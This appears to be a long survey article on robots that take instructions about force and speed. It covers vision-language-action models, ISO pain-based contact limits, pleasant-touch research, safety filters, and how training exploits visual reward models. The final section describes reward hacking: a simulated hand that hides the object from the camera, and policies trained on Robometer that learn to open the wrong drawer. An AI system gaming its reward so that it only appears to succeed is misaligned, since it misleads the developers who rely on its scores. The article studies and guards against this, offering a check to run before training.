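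The wiping task also has a gap between what it measures and what the person wants, even before anyone gives the robot an instruction. The researchers used the arm's height to represent pressure, since a lower arm presses harder, and scored the robot on its position rather than its force. Height is a reasonable substitute on a simulated table that never moves. But on a slightly higher table, an arm at the same height would press harder than its owner wanted and still get a perfect score.

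### Asking again

Relative words largely avoid the problem that "gently" means different forces to different people. Suppose two owners ask for a gentle wipe and the robot starts at 0.10 on the line. One wants 0.30 and the other wants 0.55. If each "a bit more firmly" adds 0.15, the first owner can stop at 0.25 after one request, and the second reaches 0.55 after three. The owners only have to agree on which direction is firmer and recognise a good wipe when they see one, as exoskeleton wearers recognised a good push.

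With steps of 0.15, an owner can always get within 0.075 of the point she wants. If the line covers a range of 10 newtons, she can get within 1 newton of the force she wants. The robot could get closer by taking smaller steps once she says it has gone too far.

The robot also has to guess how big a change "a bit" means. *TacStyle* changes a quantity by a share of its whole range, whereas *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to double the quantity by default when someone asks for more and halve it when they ask for less. Words such as "a little" or "a lot" change the factor. If a robot is pressing with 2 newtons, doubling the force adds 2 newtons, and a step of 15% of a 10-newton range adds 1.5. At 10 newtons, doubling adds another 10, while the fixed step still adds 1.5. If the step is too large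 when the robot is wiping a table, the owner has to ask again, but the same mistake on someone's back could hurt them.

Repeated requests also work only if people ask for the right change. If a wipe seems rough because it is too fast, asking for a gentler one will reduce the pressure but not the speed.

### Whether robots act on the words

In *TacStyle*, a separate language model interprets the request, so the policy only has to respond to a number. Most VLAs receive the words directly. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models use instructions about how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp.

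The researchers, from the South Korean university KAIST, ran five VLAs on short simulated tasks and collected the failures. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate a correction from a video of each failure, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. They checked 50 of the corrections and found that 44 identified the real cause. They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting position in three ways. The first rerun had no correction but used a new random seed, which changes the random numbers the policy starts from. The second added the correction to the instruction. The third added a reversed correction, for example with "right" changed to "left".

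For the three general-purpose VLAs, trying again with a new seed rescued 28.2% of 390 failed attempts. The accurate correction rescued only 12.8%, hardly better than the reversed one at 11.8%. The other two VLAs were designed to follow instructions more reliably, but they also recovered most often with a new seed.

The corrected attempts kept the random seed that had already led to failure, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the test with new seeds. Across all five models, 10.8% of the failed attempts succeeded when repeated with accurate corrections and 10.5% with reversed ones, compared with 20.9% with a new seed alone. The extra text wasn't the problem, because 19.7% succeeded with a neutral sentence telling the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. So the models reacted to the corrections, but accurate and reversed ones had nearly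 the same effect.

Advice during the task did not help either. When a second model watched the robot and kept giving it instructions for the next step, the three general VLAs' success rate fell from 69.4% to 56.5%.

### One instruction per recording

Park and colleagues suspect that the training data are partly to blame. In most robot datasets, a single instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" covers a whole recording, in which the arm reaches, grasps, lifts and lowers. A model can use the words just to identify the task and work out the movements from the images. Often the images are enough to identify the task too. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions.

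To test their explanation, Park and colleagues divided 43,771 recordings into segments. GPT-5.4 mini used existing annotations to write a sentence describing the robot's movement in each segment. The researchers trained new versions of all five models with these sentences added to the instructions, and control versions with only the original instructions. They then compared the arm's path after a correction with its path after the reversed correction.

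With the segment descriptions, the arm moved further in the stated direction in 84% of cases. The controls and the original models did so in about 53%, close to chance. The typical difference between the two paths was 1.7 centimetres with the descriptions and about 0.2 without. The table shows how many failed attempts each group of models recovered.

| Models | New seed | Correction | Reversed correction |
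|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| All five, trained on original instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| All five, trained with segment descriptions | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

Training with the descriptions eliminated most of the harm that corrections did, but on average a new seed still rescued slightly more attempts than a correction. Unlike the original instructions, the descriptions changed during the recording and described movement. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered. Their test of direction also covered only left, right, up and down, not timing or force.

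A robot can often complete these tasks without the advice, so success is a poor measure of whether it followed the advice. The researchers therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark in which only the instruction tells the robot how to do each task. In one task, a barrier missing from the camera image blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction says which side is open. In the other two, the instruction says which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. A hand-written program could solve all three tasks.

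Whenever a model got the carrot onto the plate in the barrier task, the gripper had passed over the barrier, against the instruction. When models trained with segment descriptions completed the other tasks, they had grasped the correct end of the carrot 35% of the time and used the correct half of the towel 44% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The descriptions mostly covered directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects, so the models seem to have learned to respond to the kinds of words used in their training. If the same is true of force, a wiping robot would need recordings in which "firmly" and "lightly" go with different pressures.

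Another possible cause, according to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), is that developers don't design VLAs' action representations to preserve the distinctions that language makes. For an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the target positions for a 2-newton press and a 6-newton press are only 4 millimetres apart. A model that predicts positions to within a few millimetres could still lose the difference between gentle and firm.

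Another option is to leave the VLA unchanged and look for wording that works. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, note that instructions with similar meanings can produce very different behaviour, and that wording alone may be unable to produce some behaviour. They trained a second model to choose the wording, and to keep the original instruction when changing it would probably do harm. In familiar environments, this improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65% on a real arm. But their method selects wording by whether the task succeeds. If "set the plate down gently" failed more often than "put the plate on the table", the method could select the second wording and lose the gentleness.

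### Training on words for force

VLAs can learn words for force if their training data include force. In *Tactile-VLA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a handheld gripper with touch sensors to record 100 soft and 100 hard demonstrations of unplugging a USB cable and plugging it in elsewhere. They trained a VLA to output a target force as well as a position, then tested it with words that had not appeared in training.

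| Word | In the training data? | Force when plugging in the USB cable |
|---|---|---|
| softly | yes | 0.51 newtons |
| gently | no | 0.75 newtons |
| firmly | no | 1.98 newtons |
| rigidly | no | 2.42 newtons |
| hard | yes | 2.57 newtons |
| harder | no | 2.94 newtons |

Two vision-language-action models without touch sensing applied between 2.2 and 2.8 newtons whatever word the instruction used. Huang and colleagues' model applied forces in a sensible order for the new words, probably because pretraining on text had taught it how the words relate. The demonstrations for "softly" and "hard" determined how large those forces were. The model still succeeded in only 35% of its attempts with the USB cable.

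The right force also depends on the object. The researchers gave the model demonstrations of plugging in a charger, but didn't label them with words for force. When they later told it to do this "softly", it used 4.68 newtons, nearly twice what "hard" had meant for the USB cable. That may be reasonable for a stiffer plug, and it shows why assigning each word a fixed number of newtons wouldn't work.

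In *Tabero*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced labelled examples in simulation, without anyone having to press anything. They replayed existing recordings with different gripper stiffnesses, labelling the normal setting "firmly" or "tightly" and the lower ones "gently" or "softly". *Tacinf* describes a similar way of labelling data. In both cases, "gently" means whatever force the researchers' setting produced, which may not be what a user means by it.

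With "gently" set to a tenth of the normal stiffness, Wu and colleagues' trained model reduced its average grip from 32.4 to 3.7 newtons. The unfamiliar word "lightly" produced 14.5 newtons, almost four times as much as "gently", and "forcefully" produced 18.1. The researchers consider these intermediate forces consistent with the words' meanings. But a robot told to hold a peach "lightly" instead of "gently" could bruise it.

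The gentle grip also lowered the success rate from 86% to 52%. If developers then trained this robot with a reward for success alone, training would favour a firmer grip even when the user had said "gently", much as the espresso robot's reward favoured speed over care. Wu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to balance gentleness and success, but someone would have to decide how many more dropped objects to accept for a gentler grip.

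### Speed as a number

Speed is easier to teach than force because developers can change the speed of a recording afterwards. In *TempoVLA*, Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026) add a phrase to the instruction giving the speed as a number, such as 1.5 times normal. To create training data for that speed, they merge every three movements in a recording into two. For example, movements of 4, 6 and 5 millimetres become two of 7.5 millimetres, so the arm covers the same distance in less time. For slower speeds, they split movements into smaller ones. They never merge movements across the moment when the gripper opens or closes.

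The same scene now appears with different movements depending on the number, so the model can't do well by ignoring the number. On a real arm, commands for 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times normal speed produced speeds of 0.63, 1.29 and 1.48 times normal. In simulation, a command for double speed produced only about 1.6 times normal speed, partly because the arm's controller couldn't keep up with such large movements.

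Jing and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the real robot's speed as it worked, so that the robot could move quickly through empty space and slow down to grasp. The robot succeeded in 96% of attempts, against 88% at normal speed. With ten attempts at each of five tasks, that difference could easily be luck.

Few people would ask for 1.25 times normal speed, but a robot can also adjust its speed in response to ordinary words. *TempoBridge* (2026) describes a robot that was told to do one part of a task "quickly" and the other "slowly". In all three real tasks, its typical speed was higher in the "quickly" parts. It succeeded in 60 of 67 attempts, about as often as an ordinary VLA.

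The same method doesn't work for force, because recordings of positions leave it out. Wu and colleagues had to replay whole tasks in a simulator to get new forces, and only 36% of the replays succeeded at a tenth of the normal stiffness, compared with 60% at full stiffness. Timing also involves more than speed. Someone taking a cup from a robot cares when the robot lets go, which neither "quickly" nor "1.25 times" specifies.

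### Naming what the robot left out

Words can also tell a robot that it has left out something that matters. Annotators in the toast experiment named qualities to compare videos. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses spoken or typed corrections to change the list of features in a robot's reward. That list limited the robots that learned from pushes, because no push could teach them about a feature missing from it.

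When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If not, it adds one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it. It then widens the feature to include other electronics and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. Demonstrations determine how much weight each feature gets.

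The developers tested FLEX in seven simulated navigation scenarios and scored its paths from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). FLEX averaged at least 0.91 in every scenario, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method at doing the task, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. As in the experiments with pushes, the researchers chose the preference and showed people the path to aim for, so participants only had to describe a difference they could see.

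FLEX's developers say that dynamic tasks or deformable objects "may require additional modalities beyond language". They tested slow movements of rigid objects, where the things that matter have names, such as "laptop". Naming what matters would be harder when a robot kneads dough or dries someone's back. They add that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones people most need to tell a robot.

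Naming a feature also isn't enough if the robot can't measure it. An owner who says "you're crushing the cup" has identified the missing feature, but code can't calculate grip force without a measurement that depends on it.

FLEX also ignores how much the user wants something to change. From "Stay even further away from the laptop", it can learn that the laptop matters, but it does not use "even further" to adjust the weight it gives the laptop. TacStyle does adjust the amount, but along a line that its designers chose in advance. A robot that combined them might learn from "you're scratching the piano" that the piano needs special care, and from "a bit lighter still" how lightly to wipe it. It would need to measure pressure, though, because pressing more lightly is not the same as raising the arm.

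## Robots that touch people: measured pain limits and unmeasured comfort

A robot does not need feedback to learn that people dislike being hurt. Researchers can measure how much force causes volunteers pain, and engineers can use the results to set a limit for the robot. Factories already use such limits. The best known are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people.

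ISO/TS 15066 divides the body into regions and limits both force and pressure, which is force divided by area. Fifty newtons from a padded panel is a shove, but the same force from the tip of a screwdriver could break the skin. The limits also depend on whether the person can get away, because a robot that clamps a hand against a table keeps pressing on it, while someone who is free to move recoils from a knock. For contact lasting less than half a second, the specification allows twice the clamping limit, except on the face, skull and forehead.

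ISO included these limits unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current edition of its standard for industrial robot systems (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The new edition also no longer describes robots themselves as "collaborative", only particular applications. This makes sense because a lightweight arm becomes much more dangerous when it holds a knife.

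### Finding where pressure turns into pain

Many of the limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, paid for the study and summarises it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body.

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes a machine that pushed a rounded square plunger, 14 millimetres across, against each person's skin. The researchers held the person still, for example with vacuum mattresses. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the person pressed a button to signal that it had begun to hurt. Using a machine avoided the errors people make when they judge how hard they are pressing.

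At the pad of the index finger, the median pain threshold was 58 newtons. One person in ten felt pain at 35 newtons or less, and another one in ten felt none until at least 102 newtons. The jaw muscle was much more sensitive, with a median of 15 newtons. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Only 16 of the 12,047 measurements left a bruise, so stopping at the first sign of pain almost always prevented visible injury.

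ISO/TS 15066 nevertheless allows a clamping force of 140 newtons on the hand, well above the level at which most of these people's fingertips hurt. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens et al., 2022) explains that the study supplied only the pressure limits, which apply when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. The force limits, which apply to blunt surfaces, are estimates from older literature, and ISO regards them as preliminary. A robot has to respect both kinds of limit, so when the contact area is small, the pressure limit should stop it well before 140 newtons.

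A larger object can cause pain at a lower force than a smaller one. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square metal blocks of three sizes against six places on the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with a 7-millimetre block, 64 newtons with a 14-millimetre block and 32 newtons with a 24-millimetre block. At all six places, the middle size needed the most force to cause pain.

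If pressure alone determined pain, the largest block should have needed the most force to cause pain. Lucas and colleagues suspect that the type of tissue carrying the load changes with the size of the block. Their result also casts doubt on Zanella and colleagues' rule, derived from the pressure limits, that doubling the contact area lets a robot move twice as fast. The middle block was the same size as the Mainz plunger, so the forces measured at Mainz may be too high for larger and smaller contacts. The new study was small, included no women and used a hand-cranked device, so someone should repeat it before ISO changes any limits.

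Even one person's pain threshold varies from test to test. When Lucas and colleagues tested the same spot on the same man three times, his highest and lowest readings typically differed by about 11 newtons.

### From a force to a speed

A robot that waits until it feels a collision usually reacts too late to reduce the first peak of force. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a maximum speed before contact. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, and at that moment the two masses are moving at the same speed. The kinetic energy they have lost is now in the spring:

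½ · μ · v² = F² / (2k)

Here v is the robot's speed relative to the body part before contact, F is the peak force and k is the stiffness of the tissue. The reduced mass μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the share of each that takes part in the collision:

μ = 1 / (1/m_robot + 1/m_body)

Setting F to the limit and solving for v gives

v_max = F_max / √(μ · k)

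Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values. A hand has a clamping limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 newtons per metre) and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. For the robot, Zanella and colleagues use a Franka Panda, a common research arm. The specification takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, which comes to 5.545 kilograms for this arm with nothing in its grip. So

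μ = 1 / (1/5.545 + 1/0.6) ≈ 0.541 kg

v_max = 140 / √(0.541 × 75,000) ≈ 0.69 metres per second

For a brief knock, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons and the permitted speed to 1.39 metres per second. A hand already against a table cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues argue that engineers should treat its mass as infinite. This makes μ equal to the robot's own 5.545 kilograms and lowers the permitted speed to 0.22 metres per second. The specification's method still uses 0.6 kilograms for the hand and would allow 0.69 metres per second, so the researchers warn that it may underestimate the risk of clamping.

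The same calculation for other parts of the body gives very different speeds.

| Body region | Clamping force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, brief contact | Speed limit, body part trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.32 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
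| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

A robot that cannot detect which part of a person it might hit must operate as if it could hit the face. If it could also trap someone, it can move at only 10 centimetres per second.

### What a pain limit leaves out

These limits are for healthy people at work. ISO (2025) excludes medical uses, healthcare and places open to the public from the scope of ISO 10218-2:2025. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482. The factory limits may not be safe in a nursing home, because pressure that is harmless to a metalworker could tear fragile skin or reopen a wound. DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to sick people.

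The limits mainly cover collisions, but a robot that helps someone walk may hold her arm for ten minutes. Zanella and colleagues point out that prolonged or repeated contact can cause strain, discomfort and overuse injuries, which existing standards don't address.

The volunteers in Mainz had agreed to the test, knew when the pressure was coming and could stop it with a button. Someone whose wrist a robot grips unexpectedly has none of these advantages, and may be frightened by a force far below her pain threshold and trust the robot less afterwards. The force limit would be the same whether she had asked for help, had refused it or was asleep.

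### A pleasant speed that people may not be able to name

Below the pain threshold, people still prefer some kinds of touch to others. In *Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans*, Löken, Wessberg and colleagues (2009) stroked people's skin with a soft brush at six speeds from 0.1 to 30 centimetres per second, asked for ratings of pleasantness, and recorded the activity of individual nerve fibres. People rated speeds between 1 and 10 centimetres per second most pleasant. One type of nerve fibre, called C-tactile, also responded most strongly in that range, while the faster-conducting fibres did not.

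The ratings reveal a preference that people could hardly have given as a number. Someone can say that one stroke feels nicer than another without knowing how fast either was, or even that speed made the difference. People may not feel the signal from these fibres distinctly either. *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value* (Pawling, Cannon and colleagues, 2017) cites patients who have lost their large touch fibres but still have the C-tactile ones, and who describe the sensation as vague.

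A pain limit doesn't help in choosing between these strokes, because a soft brush stays far below it at all six speeds. The speed limits in the table don't help either, because they apply to a robot colliding with someone, not to one moving along the skin.

On average, people prefer to be stroked at about 3 centimetres per second (Sailer, Hausmann and Croy, 2020, *Pleasantness Only?*), and a designer could program a massage robot to use that speed. *Modeling affective touch pleasantness across skin types at the individual level* reports that individuals also have a reliable and stable basic curve relating pleasantness to speed. But different people's curves may peak at different speeds, so the average may not suit everyone.

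Ratings also depend on what came before. In Löken (2009), *A Pathway for Pleasant Touch*, people stroked first on the palm and then on the arm found the palm less pleasant than the arm, while people stroked in the opposite order rated the two about equally. It would therefore be sensible for a robot to start at 3 centimetres per second and adjust its speed to each person's reactions.

### Forces and feelings in physical care

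Contact force can also be a misleading measure of comfort during care. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) measured contact forces, heart rate and skin conductance while a humanoid robot guided older adults as they walked. Each person tried three ways of touching the robot and one condition without contact.

One of the three holds produced the lowest typical force, probably because many people only pretended to rest their arm on the robot, rather than because it was the most comfortable. Several found the posture awkward, and people were often unsure where to put their arm. Training a robot with a reward for low contact force would have favoured this hold, even though it would have given very little support to a person who needed it.

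The bodily signals did not show which hold was best. Skin conductance suggested slightly less stress without contact, but in two conditions the electrodes lay against the robot's warm surface, which may have affected the readings. Heart rate showed no significant differences. All the participants could walk unaided, but someone at risk of falling might welcome a firmer hold.

*PrioriTouch* (2025) presents a robot arm that adapts to people's preferences about contact along its whole length. In a test with 11 people aged 21 to 28, the robot touched their right arm as they sat in a wheelchair, or their lower abdomen as they lay on a bed. They gave feedback either by describing the contact or by setting its magnitude. Ten of the 11 preferred describing it, and on average they found this less mentally demanding, less hurried and less irritating.

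This fits the evidence that people know when a touch is wrong without knowing the right number. But the ratings were about giving feedback, not about how the touch felt, and none of these young adults had limited mobility. People who depend on such a robot every day might want more precise control or find it hard to speak up.

### Putting a limit around a learned policy

A robot can learn its manner from feedback and still obey a fixed limit. One way is to put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter leaves a safe command alone and changes an unsafe one as little as possible:

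choose u to minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to predicted force ≤ F_max

Suppose a washing robot's arm has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and its designers have set a force limit of 10 newtons. If the policy sets a target 14 millimetres below the surface of someone's back, the arm would press with about 14 newtons, so the filter raises the target to a depth of 10 millimetres. A target 6 millimetres deep would produce about 6 newtons, which is within the limit, so the filter leaves it unchanged even if the person wants only 3 newtons.

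*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviews filters of this kind, which can also enforce limits that people give in words, such as a maximum of 5 newtons on a cable. The review warns that large robot models still misjudge which forces and areas an instruction refers to. The filter's predictions can also be wrong, because the physics changes abruptly when a hand makes contact or starts to slip.

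Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield that limits the robot's energy instead. In each control cycle, it adds a braking manoeuvre to the robot's next intended movement and calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be during both, assuming that no part of the person moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If they could touch, the shield checks whether the robot might trap the person and whether its energy is low enough for that kind of contact. The robot makes the movement only if the movement and braking manoeuvre pass. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

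The energy limit also depends on what the robot is holding. For a trapped hand, it is 0.49 joules with a blunt surface but 0.02 joules with an edge, because earlier experiments had found ISO's limits too high to prevent edges from damaging skin. Thumm and colleagues tested four tool shapes on a measuring device set up to represent five body parts. No measured force exceeded its limit.

The shield slowed the robot only slightly. The researchers used recordings of six people working at a table to simulate a robot moving among them. With the shield, the robot covered 92.6% of the distance it would have covered without any safety system, compared with 59.2% for a robot that stopped whenever contact was possible.

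These guarantees depend on tracking the person accurately and on the person not moving into the robot in a way that hurts them. The shield also limits only the initial impact, so a robot needs another system to control steady pressing. The shield is therefore much more useful for a robot that passes tools than for one that gives massages, because most of the contact in a massage is deliberate.

A force limit can greatly reduce the harm from a bad reward, but it doesn't correct the reward. Suppose a washing robot earns reward for removing dirt, and pressing harder removes more. Its user would like 4 newtons, but without a limit, training might push the force to 60. A limit of 20 newtons would prevent an injury, but the robot would be likely to press with 20 every time, five times the force the user wants, since pressing more gently never earns more reward. The robot could also earn more by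 rubbing the same spot for longer, which a limit on force alone would not stop.

Feedback therefore has to determine what the robot does below the limit. If a user says 12 newtons is too hard, the robot could lower its limit for that part of her body, while its designers prevent any feedback from raising the limit above the original 20 newtons. If the robot misunderstood her, it would probably wash her back badly but not bruise it.

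## Opening the wrong drawer: how training exploits a reward that judges by sight

Below a force limit, a robot still does whatever its reward favours, and many robot rewards depend only on what a camera shows. Training exploited this in an early case of reward hacking, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Researchers trained simulated robots on people's judgements. Every so often, a person watched two short clips of a robot and picked the one closer to the goal. A reward model learned from these choices, and the robot trained on the model's scores. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

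In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Training reinforces whatever people approve of, so this can happen without any intention to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which retells the story, points out that people saw the scene from only one angle. The original researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

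### Reward models that score video

Asking a person about each attempt is slow, so developers increasingly use general reward models that score videos of robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to rate a robot's progress on an instruction from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it short. In simulation, reward models that were more accurate on unseen recordings also trained better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers conclude that this accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

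Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a similar model on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames of video. Some of its training videos were paired with the instruction for a different task, and the correct progress for these was zero. On a real arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a VLA's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. With RoboReward, the rate reached only 55%, and Liang and colleagues attribute this to RoboReward giving top scores for unrelated tasks, such as picking up the wrong object.

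### The middle drawer and the upper one

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer makes the same kind of mistake. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The robot used a diffusion policy, like the peeling robot's, and had learned from demonstrations. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further out.

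The researchers then trained the policy by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts. The reward was Robometer's estimate, at the end of each attempt, of the probability that it had succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same policy on true completion, which the simulator measured by how far the middle drawer had opened. They also ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training.

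| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and wrong-drawer failures rose in every Robometer run. Training on RoboReward-8B, the larger of Lee and colleagues' two models, had much the same effect as training on Robometer. The task, starting policy and training method stayed the same, so the reward must have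 caused the difference.

In 120 attempts per condition, the real robot opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often after training on Robometer than after training on true completion. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Unlike the grasping hand, this robot also got better at its task, and its success rate rose from 17% to 27%. A developer who tracked only that rate might well have concluded that the reward was working.

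### Why the usual checks passed

Before using a reward model, developers usually check whether it scores successes above failures. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Robometer achieved a respectable 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure fell to 0.539, barely better than chance.

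The first number hides the second because most failures were easy to recognise. The starting policy failed 424 times, and in 352 of those attempts it opened neither drawer far enough to count. Robometer's measure for successes against these other failures was 0.914. The overall measure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first measure would have been zero, but the total would still have been 0.76.

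Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions to find out what Robometer had failed to detect. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero, so Robometer was sensitive to the type of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer detected that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the right one.

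Its training on mismatched instructions may not have helped, because a video from a different task usually looks very different. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. These examples probably need to be quite specific, since RoboReward-8B also failed the top-drawer test even though Lee and colleagues had included near-miss instructions in RoboReward's training.

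The other usual check, whether success rises during training, has a similar weakness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a better policy does not by itself show that the reward measures progress faithfully. The correlation in *RoboReward* doesn't show this either, because it concerns how often robots succeeded, not what they did when they failed.

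### Which outcomes training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain their results with a formula for reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Such training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the new policy's behaviour have moved from those of the starting policy. The best solution multiplies the probability of each possible attempt by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all attempts with the same outcome earn the same reward, then

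new share = old share × exp(reward/β) ÷ total

where the total adds up old share × exp(reward/β) over all the outcomes. Because β divides the reward here, a smaller β means stronger training. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, where β multiplies the reward, a larger β has the stronger effect.

When training is weak (β is large), an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts an average reward of 0.32 overall, with 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Successes were therefore 0.32 above the overall average and wrong-drawer failures 0.29 above it. Even though successes scored slightly higher, the formula predicts that both outcomes will grow at nearly the same relative rate, at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

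To estimate the size of the changes, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. Over eight training runs, including three that repeated the experiment, the actual rises were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because it can only adjust how much each existing attempt counts, while training can also produce new behaviour.

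Strong training favours whatever earns the highest scores. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could select only among 24 fixed sets of random numbers for the policy to start from. In one run that trained on Robometer's score, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, while the average score more than doubled. A developer would have noticed this failure, but the milder version, in which success goes up, is easier to miss.

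Luo and colleagues ran the restricted experiment 20 times, across two tasks and two visual rewards, and found a clear rise in wrong-object failures in 11 of the runs.

### A prediction made before training

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it as a forecast. They used a second task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a second cube alone. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack took the place of a right one, and what mattered was which of the two scored higher.

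When the second cube was nearly the same red as the correct one, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube was in the lower position. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common if the near-red cube was in the lower position, but not if the cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if the correct cube stayed in the upper position but training included a blue second cube as well as the near-red one, because Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube so low that, over both colours, stacks from the correct cube's position scored higher.

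All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on Robometer's reward raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two, Robometer's reward also eliminated wrong stacks, and the robot stacked the right cube at least 84% of the time. The forecast was that wrong stacks would increase, without an estimate of how much. Still, swapping two cubes turned a harmful reward into a good one, which would be hard to explain if Robometer were simply inaccurate.

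Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check for developers to run before training. The starting policy attempts the task repeatedly, someone labels the outcomes, and the reward model scores the attempts. If the unwanted outcome scores higher on average than the attempts it would replace, training will probably make that outcome more common. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were right in all nine studies where they tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and someone has to judge which attempts the unwanted outcome would replace.

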